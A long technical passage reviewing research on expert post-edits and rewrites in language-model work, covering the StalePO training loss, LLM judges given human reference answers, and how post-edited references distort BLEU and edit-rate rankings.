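Old pairs may still be useful with ordinary DPO. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs in which both answers came from weaker models. Imitating the preferred answers lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. They suggest that the difference between two poor answers can still point towards a better one.

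However, a pair only indicates the direction in which answers should change, not how far. In another experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model to prefer answers with three bold headings to answers with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings to 81.1, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. If editors regularly shortened drafts to save themselves work, a model trained on their edits might shorten its answers far more than any of the editors had.

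### StalePO, a loss for old post-edits

Amazon's translation service had this problem with post-edits of its older systems. Editors had corrected the old systems' style, which the new model also got wrong, but the corrected translations were otherwise mostly worse than the new model's. *StalePO*, published in September 2026, proposes a loss that learns from the corrections without imitating the whole post-edit:

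L = σ(r̃(y_w)) − σ(r̃(y_w) − r̃(y_l)) + λ · max(0, log[π_ref(y_b | x) / π_θ(y_b | x)])

The quantity r̃(y) is a modified version of the log-ratio in DPO:

r̃(y) = β ( log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α D(y) )

Here y_w is the post-edit, y_l is the old system's translation, and y_b is a translation the new model wrote before this training began. λ, α and D are used in the parts below, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in DPO.

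The **downward term**, σ(r̃(y_w)), gets smaller as the post-edit becomes less likely. It discourages the model from imitating a translation that is worse than its own.

The **ordering term**, −σ(r̃(y_w) − r̃(y_l)), gets smaller as the post-edit's score rises relative to the old translation's, which preserves the editor's preference. When training starts, the downward and ordering terms push the post-edit equally hard in opposite directions, so only the old translation becomes less likely. Because σ is steepest at zero, the ordering term's upward push weakens as the gap between the scores widens. The post-edit then tends to become less likely too, although the loss does not guarantee it. D'Oosterlinck's lowering loss consists of the same two terms without the D(y) adjustment.

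The **anchor**, max(0, log[π_ref(y_b | x) / π_θ(y_b | x)]), penalizes making the model's own earlier translation less likely. The penalty equals the drop in that translation's log-probability, or zero if the log-probability rises. The anchor's weight, λ, was 1 in the main experiment.

**The token-level term** is α D(y), where D(y) measures how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from the original model's, and α is a weight, set to 0.25. D(y) is the sum, over every token in the translation, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. It can detect differences that total probability misses, since two models can give a sentence the same total probability while predicting its individual words very differently. The researchers included the term to stop the model from overusing a few words.

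GPT-OSS 120B was trained on about 24,000 English–Hindi post-edits, selected because they made the style more conversational or fixed punctuation. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked 5,000 new segments on seven aspects of quality. The main measure was the share of segments that passed all seven checks. The pass rates were withheld under company policy, so the figures are changes in percentage points from the model before this training.

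| Training | Passed all checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the post-edits | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Downward and ordering terms | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| The same terms with the anchor | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |
| StalePO, checked by translators | +13.8 | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 |

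DPO made no detectable difference, since results varied by more than 0.4 points when the researchers regenerated the translations. StalePO's gain is far too large to be explained by that variation. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found nearly the same overall improvement as the LLM judge, but more than twice the gain in fluency.

The anchor appears to be essential, since results stayed close to the untrained model's without it. The version without the token-level term still achieved half the gain, so the researchers slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the method needs downward movement, the anchor and the token-level term together. Each method's figures come from a single training run, so the sizes of the gains might change in another run.

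The model had learned to simplify, and sometimes did so where it shouldn't have. The translators traced most of the loss of accuracy to small stretches of text left untranslated, and found hardly any change in mistranslations or omissions. A shopping site may accept that loss for a more natural style, but a method that reduced the accuracy of medical answers to improve their style would need much closer checking.

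For English–Turkish, the researchers used 10,000 post-edits without selecting them for style. StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2. Accuracy rose by a point, so its decline in Hindi may have come from selecting edits that simplified the style. No translators checked the Turkish results.

*StalePO* names two situations that the method does not suit. In the first, the new model already beats the post-edits on every aspect of quality and can learn nothing from them. In the second, the post-edits are better than the model's translations on every aspect, and the developer should simply train the model to imitate them. A developer with old expert rewrites can check whether either situation applies by having experts compare a sample of the rewrites with the new model's answers, judging accuracy, completeness and style separately.

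## Does a human reference help a judge choose between two answers?

An expert's answer can form half of a preference pair, and it can also serve as a reference when a judge chooses between two other answers to the same question. LLM judges usually agree with people more often when given a correct reference, especially on questions the judges can't answer themselves. But most of the evidence comes from references that people wrote from scratch or that models wrote alone, so it is only indirect evidence about expert rewrites.

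### Three ways to use a reference

Suppose a patient asks whether she can stop her eye drops once her eye feels normal. The surgeon's reference answer is "Finish the course even if the eye feels normal." One model's answer is "Finish the course unless the eye feels normal." Another model's answer is "No. Keep using them for as long as your surgeon prescribed."

The evaluator can put the reference in the judge's prompt. Lyu and colleagues' prompt gives the judging criteria and two worked examples, then the question, the two model answers and the human answer. They instruct the judge to consult the human answer when deciding whether each model answer follows the instruction, sounds natural and is accurate. The judge then replies "A", "B" or "tie". A capable judge should detect that the first answer about eye drops reverses the surgeon's advice.

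The evaluator can instead pick the answer that scores as more similar to the reference. One method uses an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and measures how close two vectors are in direction. This takes little compute, but the first answer might well score higher because it shares nearly all its words with the reference.

A third option is to ask the judge whether a model's answer is better than the reference. This wastes much of the expert's knowledge, because the judge has to decide whether the expert is right instead of using the expert's answer to check the models' answers.

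Evaluators of long answers now often choose the first method. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, uses it on the grounds that two sound legal solutions can differ greatly in wording, so similarity alone can't measure quality. Three LLM judges from different developers each read the case, the reference solution and the model's essay, and the final score is the median of their scores. The judges also score the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. If a judge gave high marks to either of the last two, its other marks would be hard to trust.

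References may matter more when a judge scores one answer at a time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that scores without a reference clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers look strong in isolation. Showing two answers side by side can reduce this clustering, but it doesn't show the judge which one is correct.

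### A test on 1,752 pairs

Lyu and colleagues tested human references on 438 prompts. For each prompt, they took answers from four of 32 models and paired each with an answer from Llama 3.1 405B. Two of the four were longer than Llama's answer and two were shorter, so a judge could not do well just by favouring the longer answer. Most of the references came from an existing collection of human-written answers, and hired experts wrote the rest.

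The 16 annotators never saw the references, so a judge could not agree with them more often just because both had read the same text. The table shows how often each judge matched the annotators' most common choice.

| Judge | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| Smallest Llama 3.1 model | 58.7% | 56.8% |

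The three larger judges improved with the reference, and Llama 70B then agreed with the annotators slightly more often than they agreed with one another (67.0%). The smallest judge got worse, perhaps because it could not make good use of the extra text. All these judges are now old, so the direction of the changes is more useful than the percentages.

The gains are also small. Llama 70B's gain of 1.7 points amounts to about 30 of the 1,752 pairs. In a separate test of the prompt's wording, removing the two worked examples lowered the same judge's score by 2.8 points.

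The average hides large differences between the 11 types of task:

| Task | Llama 70B without reference | With reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8% | 73.0% | +8.2 |
| Reasoning over numbers | 66.8% | 73.8% | +7.0 |
| Generating text, such as a poem | 64.1% | 70.3% | +6.2 |
| Extracting information | 69.7% | 75.6% | +5.9 |
| Combining several documents | 63.5% | 66.0% | +2.5 |
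| Classification | 66.0% | 68.1% | +2.1 |
| Rewriting a text | 73.4% | 75.4% | +2.0 |
| Summarising | 68.0% | 66.9% | −1.1 |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% | −2.8 |
| Open questions | 58.5% | 55.3% | −3.2 |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% | −5.0 |

Most of the table fits the idea that references help less when many answers are acceptable, but two rows don't. The reference helped with generated text, where many answers are acceptable, and hurt fact checking, where few are. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both improved on fact checking with the reference, so the loss there may be specific to Llama. With only about 160 pairs per task on average, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

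Choosing the answer whose embedding was more similar to the human answer's matched the annotators 62.5% of the time, less often than Llama 70B did without a reference. It did better than the LLM judges on fact checking and open questions, so Lyu and colleagues used it for those two tasks in their final benchmark. But on open questions, picking the shorter answer matched the annotators even more often, so the similarity score may have worked partly by favouring answers as short as the human ones.

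The benchmark's results suggest the same problem. GPT4All 13B won only 9.9% of its comparisons overall but 90.2% on open questions. Mistral Large, which tied for first place overall, won 58.8% on open questions.

Lyu and colleagues also had the judges compare model answers directly with the human ones. All four strongly preferred the model answers, even though most judged better with the human answer as context. The researchers suspect that the judges favor the style of model text. The annotators did not make the same comparison, and people sometimes rate model output above human references too, so the judges may have been partly right. Either way, a judge can use a fact or a required format from an answer it rates lower.

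Human references also helped the LLM judges more than GPT-4 Turbo's references did. GPT-4 Turbo's references worked better for similarity scores, probably because model answers resemble one another. Rewrites keep some of a model's text, so they may help LLM judges less than references written entirely by humans. But nobody had corrected GPT-4 Turbo's answers, so the human references may have been more useful because they contained fewer mistakes.

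### When the judge does not know the answer

A reference should help most when it supplies knowledge that the judge lacks. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 business and finance questions. Financial professionals wrote the questions and reference answers from scratch, taking about an hour per pair. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark.

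In one finance question, a business leases telephones for two years from April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. The question asks how the lease affects the accounts for 2023. The payments add up to $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. Suppose one model answers $7,875 and another answers $3,000, the amount the business paid in 2023. A judge that doesn't know the accounting rule could easily choose the second answer, but with the reference it only has to compare the figures.

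Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each answer as correct, incorrect or unclear. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict. They then formed 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked five of the models to judge them. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if its choice changed with the order.

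GPT-4o already agreed closely with the graders without a reference on questions it had answered correctly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. A human reference raised it to 0.92. The next table shows agreement on the questions that each judge had answered wrongly.

| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
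| Phi-4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The human reference made a large difference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had earlier reported a similar result, that models given a reference could accurately judge answers even to questions they had got wrong. Newer judges can answer many more questions, so they should need references less often, but evaluators want experts for the questions that models still get wrong.

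The study's design partly explains the size of the gain. The human graders also saw the reference, and their guidelines told them to grade as if it were right even if they noticed an error, so a judge with the same reference was following the same answer key. This is a much easier test than the one by Lyu and colleagues, whose annotators worked without references. That probably explains some of the difference between a gain of two or three percentage points and a kappa that more than doubles, although the finance questions were also harder and had clearer answers.

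### How good does the reference have to be?

Krumdick and colleagues also varied the quality of the reference, using only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The figures combine all five judges.

| Reference | Agreement with graders (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Human answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o answer that graders had marked correct | 0.61 |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
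| Human answer, edited to make it wrong | 0.21 |

A reference edited to contain a mistake was far worse than no reference. An unrelated reference did little harm overall, presumably because the judges could see that it was irrelevant, whereas the edited references looked right.

The second row comes closest here to testing accepted drafts. Checked GPT-4o answers gave the judges most of the benefit of human ones, and Krumdick and colleagues conclude that checking a model's answer is enough. The difference between 0.69 and 0.61 may overstate the advantage of human references, because the graders had used those same references. But the graders could compare GPT-4o's answers with a finished solution. An expert who approves a draft usually has no such solution and will probably miss more errors.

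The study also contains something close to expert rewrites. MT-Bench came with reference answers by GPT-4, and the researchers found that 15 of the 40 they needed had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. For example, GPT-4 got a sign wrong and calculated the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3. The researchers corrected the 15 faulty answers by hand and used them alongside the finance references.

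The agreement figures combine both sets of questions. Even separate figures would not settle whether corrected drafts work as well as references written from scratch, because one set covers finance and the other covers mathematics and reasoning.

Some judges can overrule a bad reference. One edited reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and marked a correct answer as correct, although its prompt said that the reference was always right. The researchers saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o. Stronger judges may do it more often, which would protect an evaluator from some bad references. But a judge that relies on its own knowledge could also overrule an expert who is right, for instance by claiming that cataract surgery involves no needles.

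### When a good reference is too different

A correct reference can still mislead a judge if it takes a different approach from the answers. In *REVISEVAL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by having a model revise the answer being judged and using the revision as the reference. They compared this with ordinary human references on four tasks. The table shows how closely GPT-4's scores agreed with human scores (Kendall's tau multiplied by 100, so 100 would mean both put the answers in the same order).

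| Task | No reference | Human reference | Revised answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 34.6 | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| Summaries | 31.8 | 32.6 | 33.6 |
| Descriptions of data | 38.0 | 37.4 | 37.9 |
| Story endings | 23.8 | 17.6 | 25.1 |

The human reference helped most with translation, where it already resembled the answers, and made judgments worse for story endings, where it usually differed from them. In one story, a two-year-old is eating an apple. The human ending has him choke on it at a party, while the model's ending has him drop some apples he has brought from class. People gave the model's ending 3.8 points, but GPT-4 gave it 1 with the human ending as the reference and 3 with a tidied version of the model's own ending as the reference. GPT-4 also gave it 1 without any reference, so the human ending doesn't fully explain the low score.

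The method revises one of the two answers, chosen at random, and lets the reviser consult the other. With the revision as a reference, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 83.0% on MT-Bench, from 70.9% to 72.9% on AlpacaFarm, and from 72.6% to 79.0% on LLMBar, which includes answers designed to look better than they are. Asking GPT-4 to judge three times without a reference and taking a vote helped less, so the extra computation can't explain all of the gain.

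For some tasks, a judge may do better with something other than a reference. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge of news summaries did no better with a correct reference summary than with nothing (balanced accuracy was 0.552 and 0.565, respectively). The original article helped, but adding the reference summary beside it removed 82% of the gain in precision. With only the most relevant 11% of the article, the judge found nearly as many errors as with all of it.

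### Telling the judge what to do with it

Judges benefit more from a reference when the prompt explains how to use it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave 11 open models reference answers by GPT-4o and measured how often the models picked the same answer as people on five datasets. With the prompt from *HREF*, adding the reference raised accuracy from 72.5% to 74.8%. With the researchers' own prompt, it raised accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1%. Their prompt tells the judge to check facts against the reference, to study why the reference is a good answer, and to mark down material that goes beyond it.

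Weak judges gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6% with the new prompt, but Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. GPT-4o gained less than a point from references it had written itself, which makes sense because they contained little information it didn't already have.

Shi and colleagues tested whether better references would help strong judges by giving several of them human-edited references for the part of LLMBar with deliberately misleading answers. All of the judges improved. This is the most direct evidence that an edited reference can help a capable judge, but it doesn't show whether a reference written from scratch would have helped more.

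The researchers then used references to train models. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 prompts for about $40 in total, and the researchers first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate them. The Llama model then wrote five new answers to each prompt, compared every pair using the reference, and trained with DPO on its best and worst answers. After the imitation training, it scored 53.9 on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. DPO raised the score to 67.5 when the model judged without references and to 73.1 when it judged with them. An LLM judge also produced these scores, so part of the gain could come from learning features that LLM judges score highly.

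This suggests another use for old expert rewrites. In an ordinary preference pair, a rewrite that is worse than the new model's answers can make the model worse. In the second stage of this method, the model writes both answers, and the rewrite only has to help it choose between them. References from the weaker GPT-4o mini still helped, although the gain on AlpacaEval was only 1.8 points.

### References for human annotators

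People also use references to grade answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024) told annotators to mark answers like a teacher grading an exam. If the reference was "December 20", "December" was wrong, but "December 20, in Paris" was right if the added detail was true. Annotators who didn't know enough to decide could mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect".

These guidelines explain how to use a reference, but they don't measure how much it improves people's judgement. The two raters in *Beyond Case Law* agreed closely when they had the official answer, but they did not grade without it. The finance graders had references throughout, while the annotators in *HREF* had none.

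High agreement between people who share a reference does not show that the reference helped, because they would also agree if they all followed the same mistake. A proper test would give the same pairs to two groups of non-specialists, one with references and one without, and compare their choices with those of specialists who had seen no reference. The cataract questions would suit this test because non-specialists are likely to get some of them wrong.

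### Would an expert rewrite work as well?

The main argument for a rewrite is that it may contain more of the information the judge needs. The eye surgeons' from-scratch answers averaged about 15 words. If such an answer leaves out the warning against swimming, it can't help a judge choose between a model answer that gives the warning and one that doesn't. With the prompt by Shi and colleagues, the judge might also mark down the answer with the warning for going beyond the reference. A rewrite that kept the warning from the draft would avoid both problems.

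But a longer reference also gives the judge more reasons to reject a good answer. In *Beyond Case Law*, the LLM judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only about 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the answers it rejected were factually correct but less specific than they could have been. Such a strict judge might fail a short, correct answer because it leaves out a minor point that the surgeon happened to keep from the draft.

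RevisEval's results favour rewrites in one respect, since a rewrite will often resemble the model answers it helps to judge. However, RevisEval chooses at random which of the two answers to revise, partly to keep the comparison fair, whereas an expert rewrite always starts from the same draft. The rewrite may therefore resemble the answers of the model that wrote the draft more than those of other models.

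The main argument against a rewrite is that it is more likely than an answer written from scratch to repeat the model's mistakes. If the surgeon overlooks the draft's advice to stop the eye drops early, the reference will support any model that gives the same bad advice. A surgeon writing from scratch can make mistakes too, but is less likely to make that one.

The danger is greatest when the judge and the drafting model are the same or closely related. GPT-4o judged badly on questions it couldn't answer, and did even worse when given its own wrong answer as the reference. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges were more lenient towards their own incorrect answers than towards other models', especially when they had no reference or had written the reference themselves. Human references reduced this difference. A thorough rewrite might do the same, but an accepted draft is still the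 model's own text, even if an expert has confirmed it is correct.

On questions with one right answer, a carefully checked rewrite will probably help a judge almost as much as an answer written from scratch, because correctness seems to matter far more than who wrote the text. This is much less certain for open questions. In *HREF*, human references helped the judges more than GPT-4 Turbo's did, and nobody knows whether a rewrite would work more like the human answers or the model ones.

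An evaluator could test this by collecting three references for each question: a model's draft, an expert's rewrite of that draft, and an answer written from scratch by a different expert. The same LLM judge would then pick the better answer from each of several pairs of other answers, once with each reference and once with none. Some of those answers should come from the model that wrote the drafts, to show whether the rewrites bias the judge towards it. The experts who decide which answer in each pair is better should not see any of the references, because the test would otherwise favour whichever one they had read.

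## How much of the model's wording survives, and does it distort scores?

An expert who edits a draft usually keeps much of its wording. This can badly distort a score that counts matching words, because the model that wrote the draft starts closer to the reference than any other model, but it matters little to a judge who compares the meaning of two answers. Most of the evidence comes from translation, where researchers can compare post-edited machine translations with translations written from scratch.

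### Measuring what survives

The usual measure is the translation edit rate from Snover and colleagues, which is the number of word edits divided by the length of the reference. When the reference is an expert's rewrite of the draft, the rate measures how much the expert changed.

A low edit rate does not prove anchoring, because a good draft needs few edits from anyone. In *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), 18 professionals translated the same English documents into six languages, some from scratch and some by editing the output of Google Translate or a weaker open model, mBART-50. The translators did not know that there were two systems, yet they changed less of Google's text in every language. They left about 25% of Google's sentences unchanged in Dutch and Italian, but only about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Each language had only three translators, so personal habits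 may explain part of that gap, but differences in suggestibility seem unlikely to explain all of it.

Detecting anchoring requires a text by someone who never saw the draft. One of the English sentences was "Inland waterways can be a good theme to base a holiday around." The Dutch translation from mBART-50 ended, roughly, "to put a holiday around", and the editor changed "put" to "organise", which is one edit in 12 words, or 8%. Another translator, working from scratch, wrote the Dutch for "Inland waterways can be a good theme for a holiday." Turning either the machine translation or the post-edited version into this one takes six edits for ten words, or 60%. The editor fixed the wrong verb but kept a sentence structure that the other translator did not choose.

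Two people writing from scratch would also differ, so anchoring doesn't explain the whole 60%. A fair test needs at least two independently written texts to show how much variation is normal.

*StalePO* trains a model on old post-edits without having it imitate them, and its appendix measures how closely those post-edits follow the old system's output. Across 24,220 English–Hindi segments, it reports an average edit rate of 0.426 between the post-edits and the old system's output, compared with 0.517 for a newer model's output. The post-edit was closer to the old output in 55.3% of segments and to the new output in 23.7%, with the rest tied. Much of the old wording therefore survived, even though the editors made more than four edits for every ten words.

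The researchers reason that independent translations would be about equally far from both systems. That holds only if both systems' writing is equally similar to that of Amazon's translators. The old system may have shared the translators' formal vocabulary, or the new model may rephrase more freely. Measuring how much of the gap comes from anchoring would require from-scratch translations of the same segments. The researchers selected edits to style and punctuation, which probably removed most of the drafts that translators accepted unchanged. Those drafts match the old system exactly, so the gap may be wider across all of Amazon's post-edits.

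### How a wrong answer can win

Suppose a model's draft for a patient includes the sentence "You should avoid swimming for four weeks after surgery." The surgeon recommends two weeks, so she changes "four" to "two" and leaves the rest.

An evaluator then uses the surgeon's rewrite as the reference and tests two models. The model that wrote the draft repeats its wrong answer, which shares eight of its nine words with the rewrite, so its edit rate is 1/9, or 11%. The other model correctly answers, "Do not swim until two weeks have passed." This shares only two of its eight words with the rewrite and needs seven edits, a rate of 78%. Any score based on matching words will rate the wrong answer much higher, even though the surgeon corrected the one fact that mattered.

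If she had written "Do not swim for two weeks" from scratch, the correct answer would have won, with a rate of 50% against the wrong answer's 117% (the rate can exceed 100% when the reference is short). But she might equally have written "You should not go swimming for two weeks after surgery", and the wrong answer would have won again. Counting words against a single reference is unreliable no matter how the expert wrote it.

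When an expert writes a reference from scratch, its chance wording helps one model on one question and another model on the next, so these effects should largely cancel out over several hundred questions. But a rewritten model answer tends to help the same model every time, so adding more questions doesn't remove the bias.

### Rankings that came out backwards

*StalePO* also scored translations of 5,000 test segments against post-edits, using BLEU and COMET. BLEU measures how closely words and short phrases match, on a scale from 0 to 100. COMET is a trained metric that compares meaning as well as wording. Higher is better for both.

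| Training | Change in segments passing all checks (points) | BLEU | Edit rate | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.4 | 51.6% | 83.59 |
| Imitating the post-edits | +1.8 | 45.8 | 50.2% | 83.65 |
| DPO | −0.4 | 39.1 | 50.4% | 83.83 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | 36.4 | 53.5% | 82.86 |

The method with by far the largest gain in quality had the lowest BLEU and COMET scores against the post-edits of the eight versions tested. The quality checks did not use the post-edits, and professional translators confirmed most of the gain. One cause of the low scores was that the post-edits used a formal Hindi word where Amazon's style guide specified the English word "enter" in Hindi script, so the model scored lower for following the guide.

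Part of the reversal comes from training, because imitation teaches a model to reproduce post-edits like those in the test, while StalePO tends to make such post-edits less likely. The StalePO model's lower COMET score may also partly reflect worse translation, since the model left more words untranslated. The table is therefore good evidence that post-edits can be misleading references, but a poor measure of how much anchoring contributed to the reversal.

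In *INDICQE-APE*, Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict when they asked three open models to improve machine translations from English. Two models edited the machine output, and the third, sarvam-t, translated the English from scratch. The table compares the unedited machine output with whichever model came closest to the human post-edit. It counts edits in characters instead of words, and lower is better.

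| English into | Post-edits identical to the machine output | Edit rate, machine output | Edit rate, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.5% | 44.5% | 34.4% |
| Marathi | 12.2% | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| Tamil | 29.1% | 43.4% | 54.5% |
| Malayalam | 30.8% | 31.1% | 37.8% |

In three languages, the unedited translation was closer to the experts' post-edits than any model's version. Yet CometKiwi, which scores a translation against the source text without a reference, scored the models' versions higher in 11 of 12 comparisons. It gave sarvam-t the highest score in all four languages, although sarvam-t was furthest from the post-edits in every language except Hindi.

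Much of this happens because editors accept some drafts unchanged. When an editor approves the machine's output, that output becomes the reference, so it gets a perfect score and any rewording counts as an error. Kanojia and colleagues argue that the penalty for rewording grows as editors change less. But the data cover only four languages, and mainly show that Hindi differs from the other three. CometKiwi's scores could also be wrong, and they cover the unedited output for only some of the segments.

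Neither study scored the same translations against independent references, which would have shown whether the post-edits caused the reversal. A breach of the rules in the 2020 WMT competition made that comparison possible. The organisers had forbidden translators to use machine translation for the references, but the agency they hired for English–Czech edited the output of Online-B, one of the competing systems. The agency admitted this after Kloudová, Bojar and Popel investigated for *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation* (2021). The researchers hired two other professionals to translate the whole test set again.

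| Reference | BLEU, best system | BLEU, Online-B |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's post-edit of Online-B | 35.9 | 41.1 |
| New translation 1 | 36.5 | 31.1 |
| New translation 2 | 30.2 | 26.4 |

Human raters, who compared translations with the English source, gave the best system 82.8 out of 100 and Online-B 70.5. Scoring against either new reference also put the best system ahead, while scoring against the post-edit put Online-B well ahead. Changing the reference moved the gap between the two systems by 9 to 11 points.

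Raters gave the agency's translation 85.6, higher than any machine translation, so a reference can be excellent to read and still produce wrong model rankings. The translation also kept some of Online-B's mistakes, including one that turned a "Taco Tuesday" dinner at a celebrity's mansion into dinner at a nearby restaurant called Taco Tuesday.

The two new translations also show how much professional translations normally differ. Their BLEU against each other is about 26. Online-B scores 26 and 31 against them, so it is about as close to a professional's wording as another professional is. Its score of 41 against the post-edit is well above that range, which is hard to explain without anchoring.

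### Does every edited reference do this?

How much the scores are distorted depends heavily on which system's output the expert edited. In *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation*, Popović, Arčan and Lommel (2016) used post-edits of four systems' translations of the same 653 sentences. Two systems were statistical, which means they learn from translated examples, and two were rule-based. People ranked rule-based system 1 best, followed by rule-based 2, statistical 1 and statistical 2. The table gives the systems' BLEU scores.

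| Reference | Rule-based 1 | Rule-based 2 | Statistical 1 | Statistical 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-edit of rule-based 1 | 46.6 | 25.9 | 22.4 | 19.4 |
| Post-edit of rule-based 2 | 28.8 | 41.3 | 21.7 | 19.4 |
| Post-edit of statistical 1 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 41.0 | 25.8 |
| Post-edit of statistical 2 | 21.2 | 19.7 | 27.8 | 35.4 |
| Independent translation | 12.0 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 11.4 |

Every system, even the worst, ranked first when its own post-edits were the reference. Post-edits of the best system gave exactly the human ranking. With BLEU, the independent translation did not reproduce that ranking, because all four systems scored so low against it that small differences decided the order. With a measure based on runs of characters, the independent translation did much better and put the best system first.

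Popović and colleagues also found that two post-edits differed by about 34 to 43 edits per 100 words, while a post-edit and the independent translation differed by about 70. This gap probably exaggerates anchoring. Toral (2019) points out in *Post-editese* that, in the same collection, the independent translators worked from the original Czech texts, whereas the systems worked from translations of them.

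*Machine Translation Human Evaluation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison with nine neural systems, which are closer to current ones. For each of two language directions, professionals edited all nine outputs for 603 sentences from TED talks. For Dutch–German, a system's average edit rate was 30% against its own post-edit and 66% against an independent translation.

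The study also found that a system's own post-edit was the closest reference, with no ties, for only about a third of sentences, so the bias may be smaller than those figures suggest. For another third, a different system's post-edit was equally close, and for the rest it was closer. The independent translation was never the closest. Some of the wording that survives editing therefore seems to be common to machine translations, which doesn't favour any one of them. Edit rates against post-edits also agreed with human ratings better than edit rates against the independent translation did. An evaluator comparing only models may therefore lose little by using another system's post-edits, but using them to compare models with human writers would put the humans at a disadvantage.

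Other evidence also points to a modest effect. Toral describes a 2017 experiment by Daems and colleagues on English–Dutch news in which neither translation students nor a classifier using 55 text features could tell post-edits from translations written from scratch. This result is reassuring about how post-edits read but is weaker evidence about scores, because readers can miss a bias towards one system if they don't have that system's output to compare.

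Toral's own analysis did find a difference in vocabulary variety, measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Post-edits scored 1.2% to 4.8% lower than from-scratch translations in six comparisons, and all but one of the differences were clearly larger than chance. Unedited machine translations scored 2.9% to 10.9% lower, so editors restored only some of the missing variety. References with a narrower vocabulary could favour any model that chooses common words, including models that did not produce the draft.

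Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, returned to the English–Czech test and measured how well metrics agreed with human ratings of individual sentences. BLEU agreed least when it used the agency's reference, which they describe as largely post-edited (0.082, compared with 0.103 to 0.109 for three other human references). For a 2022 version of COMET, agreement was almost the same with the agency's reference (0.189) as with the others (0.191 to 0.195). The agency's reference was also the lowest in quality of the four, so anchoring may not explain all of even BLEU's lower agreement.

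### Keeping the draft's wording out of the score

The most direct remedy is to judge meaning instead of counting shared words. The post-edited reference didn't affect the raters of the Czech translations because they worked from the source text. A patient's question has no source text to check an answer against, so a judge will often still need the expert's rewrite. A person or a capable LLM judge who reads "two weeks" in the rewrite and "four weeks" in a model's answer should see the contradiction at once.

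Trained metrics such as COMET are a less certain solution. They handled the Czech reference well but ranked StalePO last. Kim and colleagues tested such metrics by deliberately damaging references and checking whether a translation's score rose when it should have fallen. When they added or removed a "not", the two best metrics failed in 4% and 7% of cases. When they swapped one name for another, the metrics failed in 23% and 27%. Name swaps reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 system pairs. The test did not include numbers, but changing "four" to "two" is a similarly small edit with a large effect on meaning, and an evaluator of medical answers should check for it.

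If the score must depend on wording, the draft should come from a good model that is not in the comparison. Popović and colleagues recommend this but warn about related systems. In their data, post-edits of one statistical system's output also raised the other statistical system's scores, and the two rule-based systems showed the same effect. Bentivogli and colleagues looked for a similar effect among systems from the same laboratory and did not find one. For chat models, it seems prudent to avoid drafts from an earlier version of a tested model, or from a model whose answers another developer used for training. Someone may also want to test a successor to the model that wrote the drafts, which is another reason for the dataset to name that model.

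Using several references helps, but only if they are not biased toward some of the tested models. When Popović and colleagues combined post-edits of all four systems' output, BLEU reproduced the human ranking. When they left out the post-edits of the best system's output, that system fell to last place. An evaluator who creates references by editing drafts from three well-known models could underrate a fourth in the same way.

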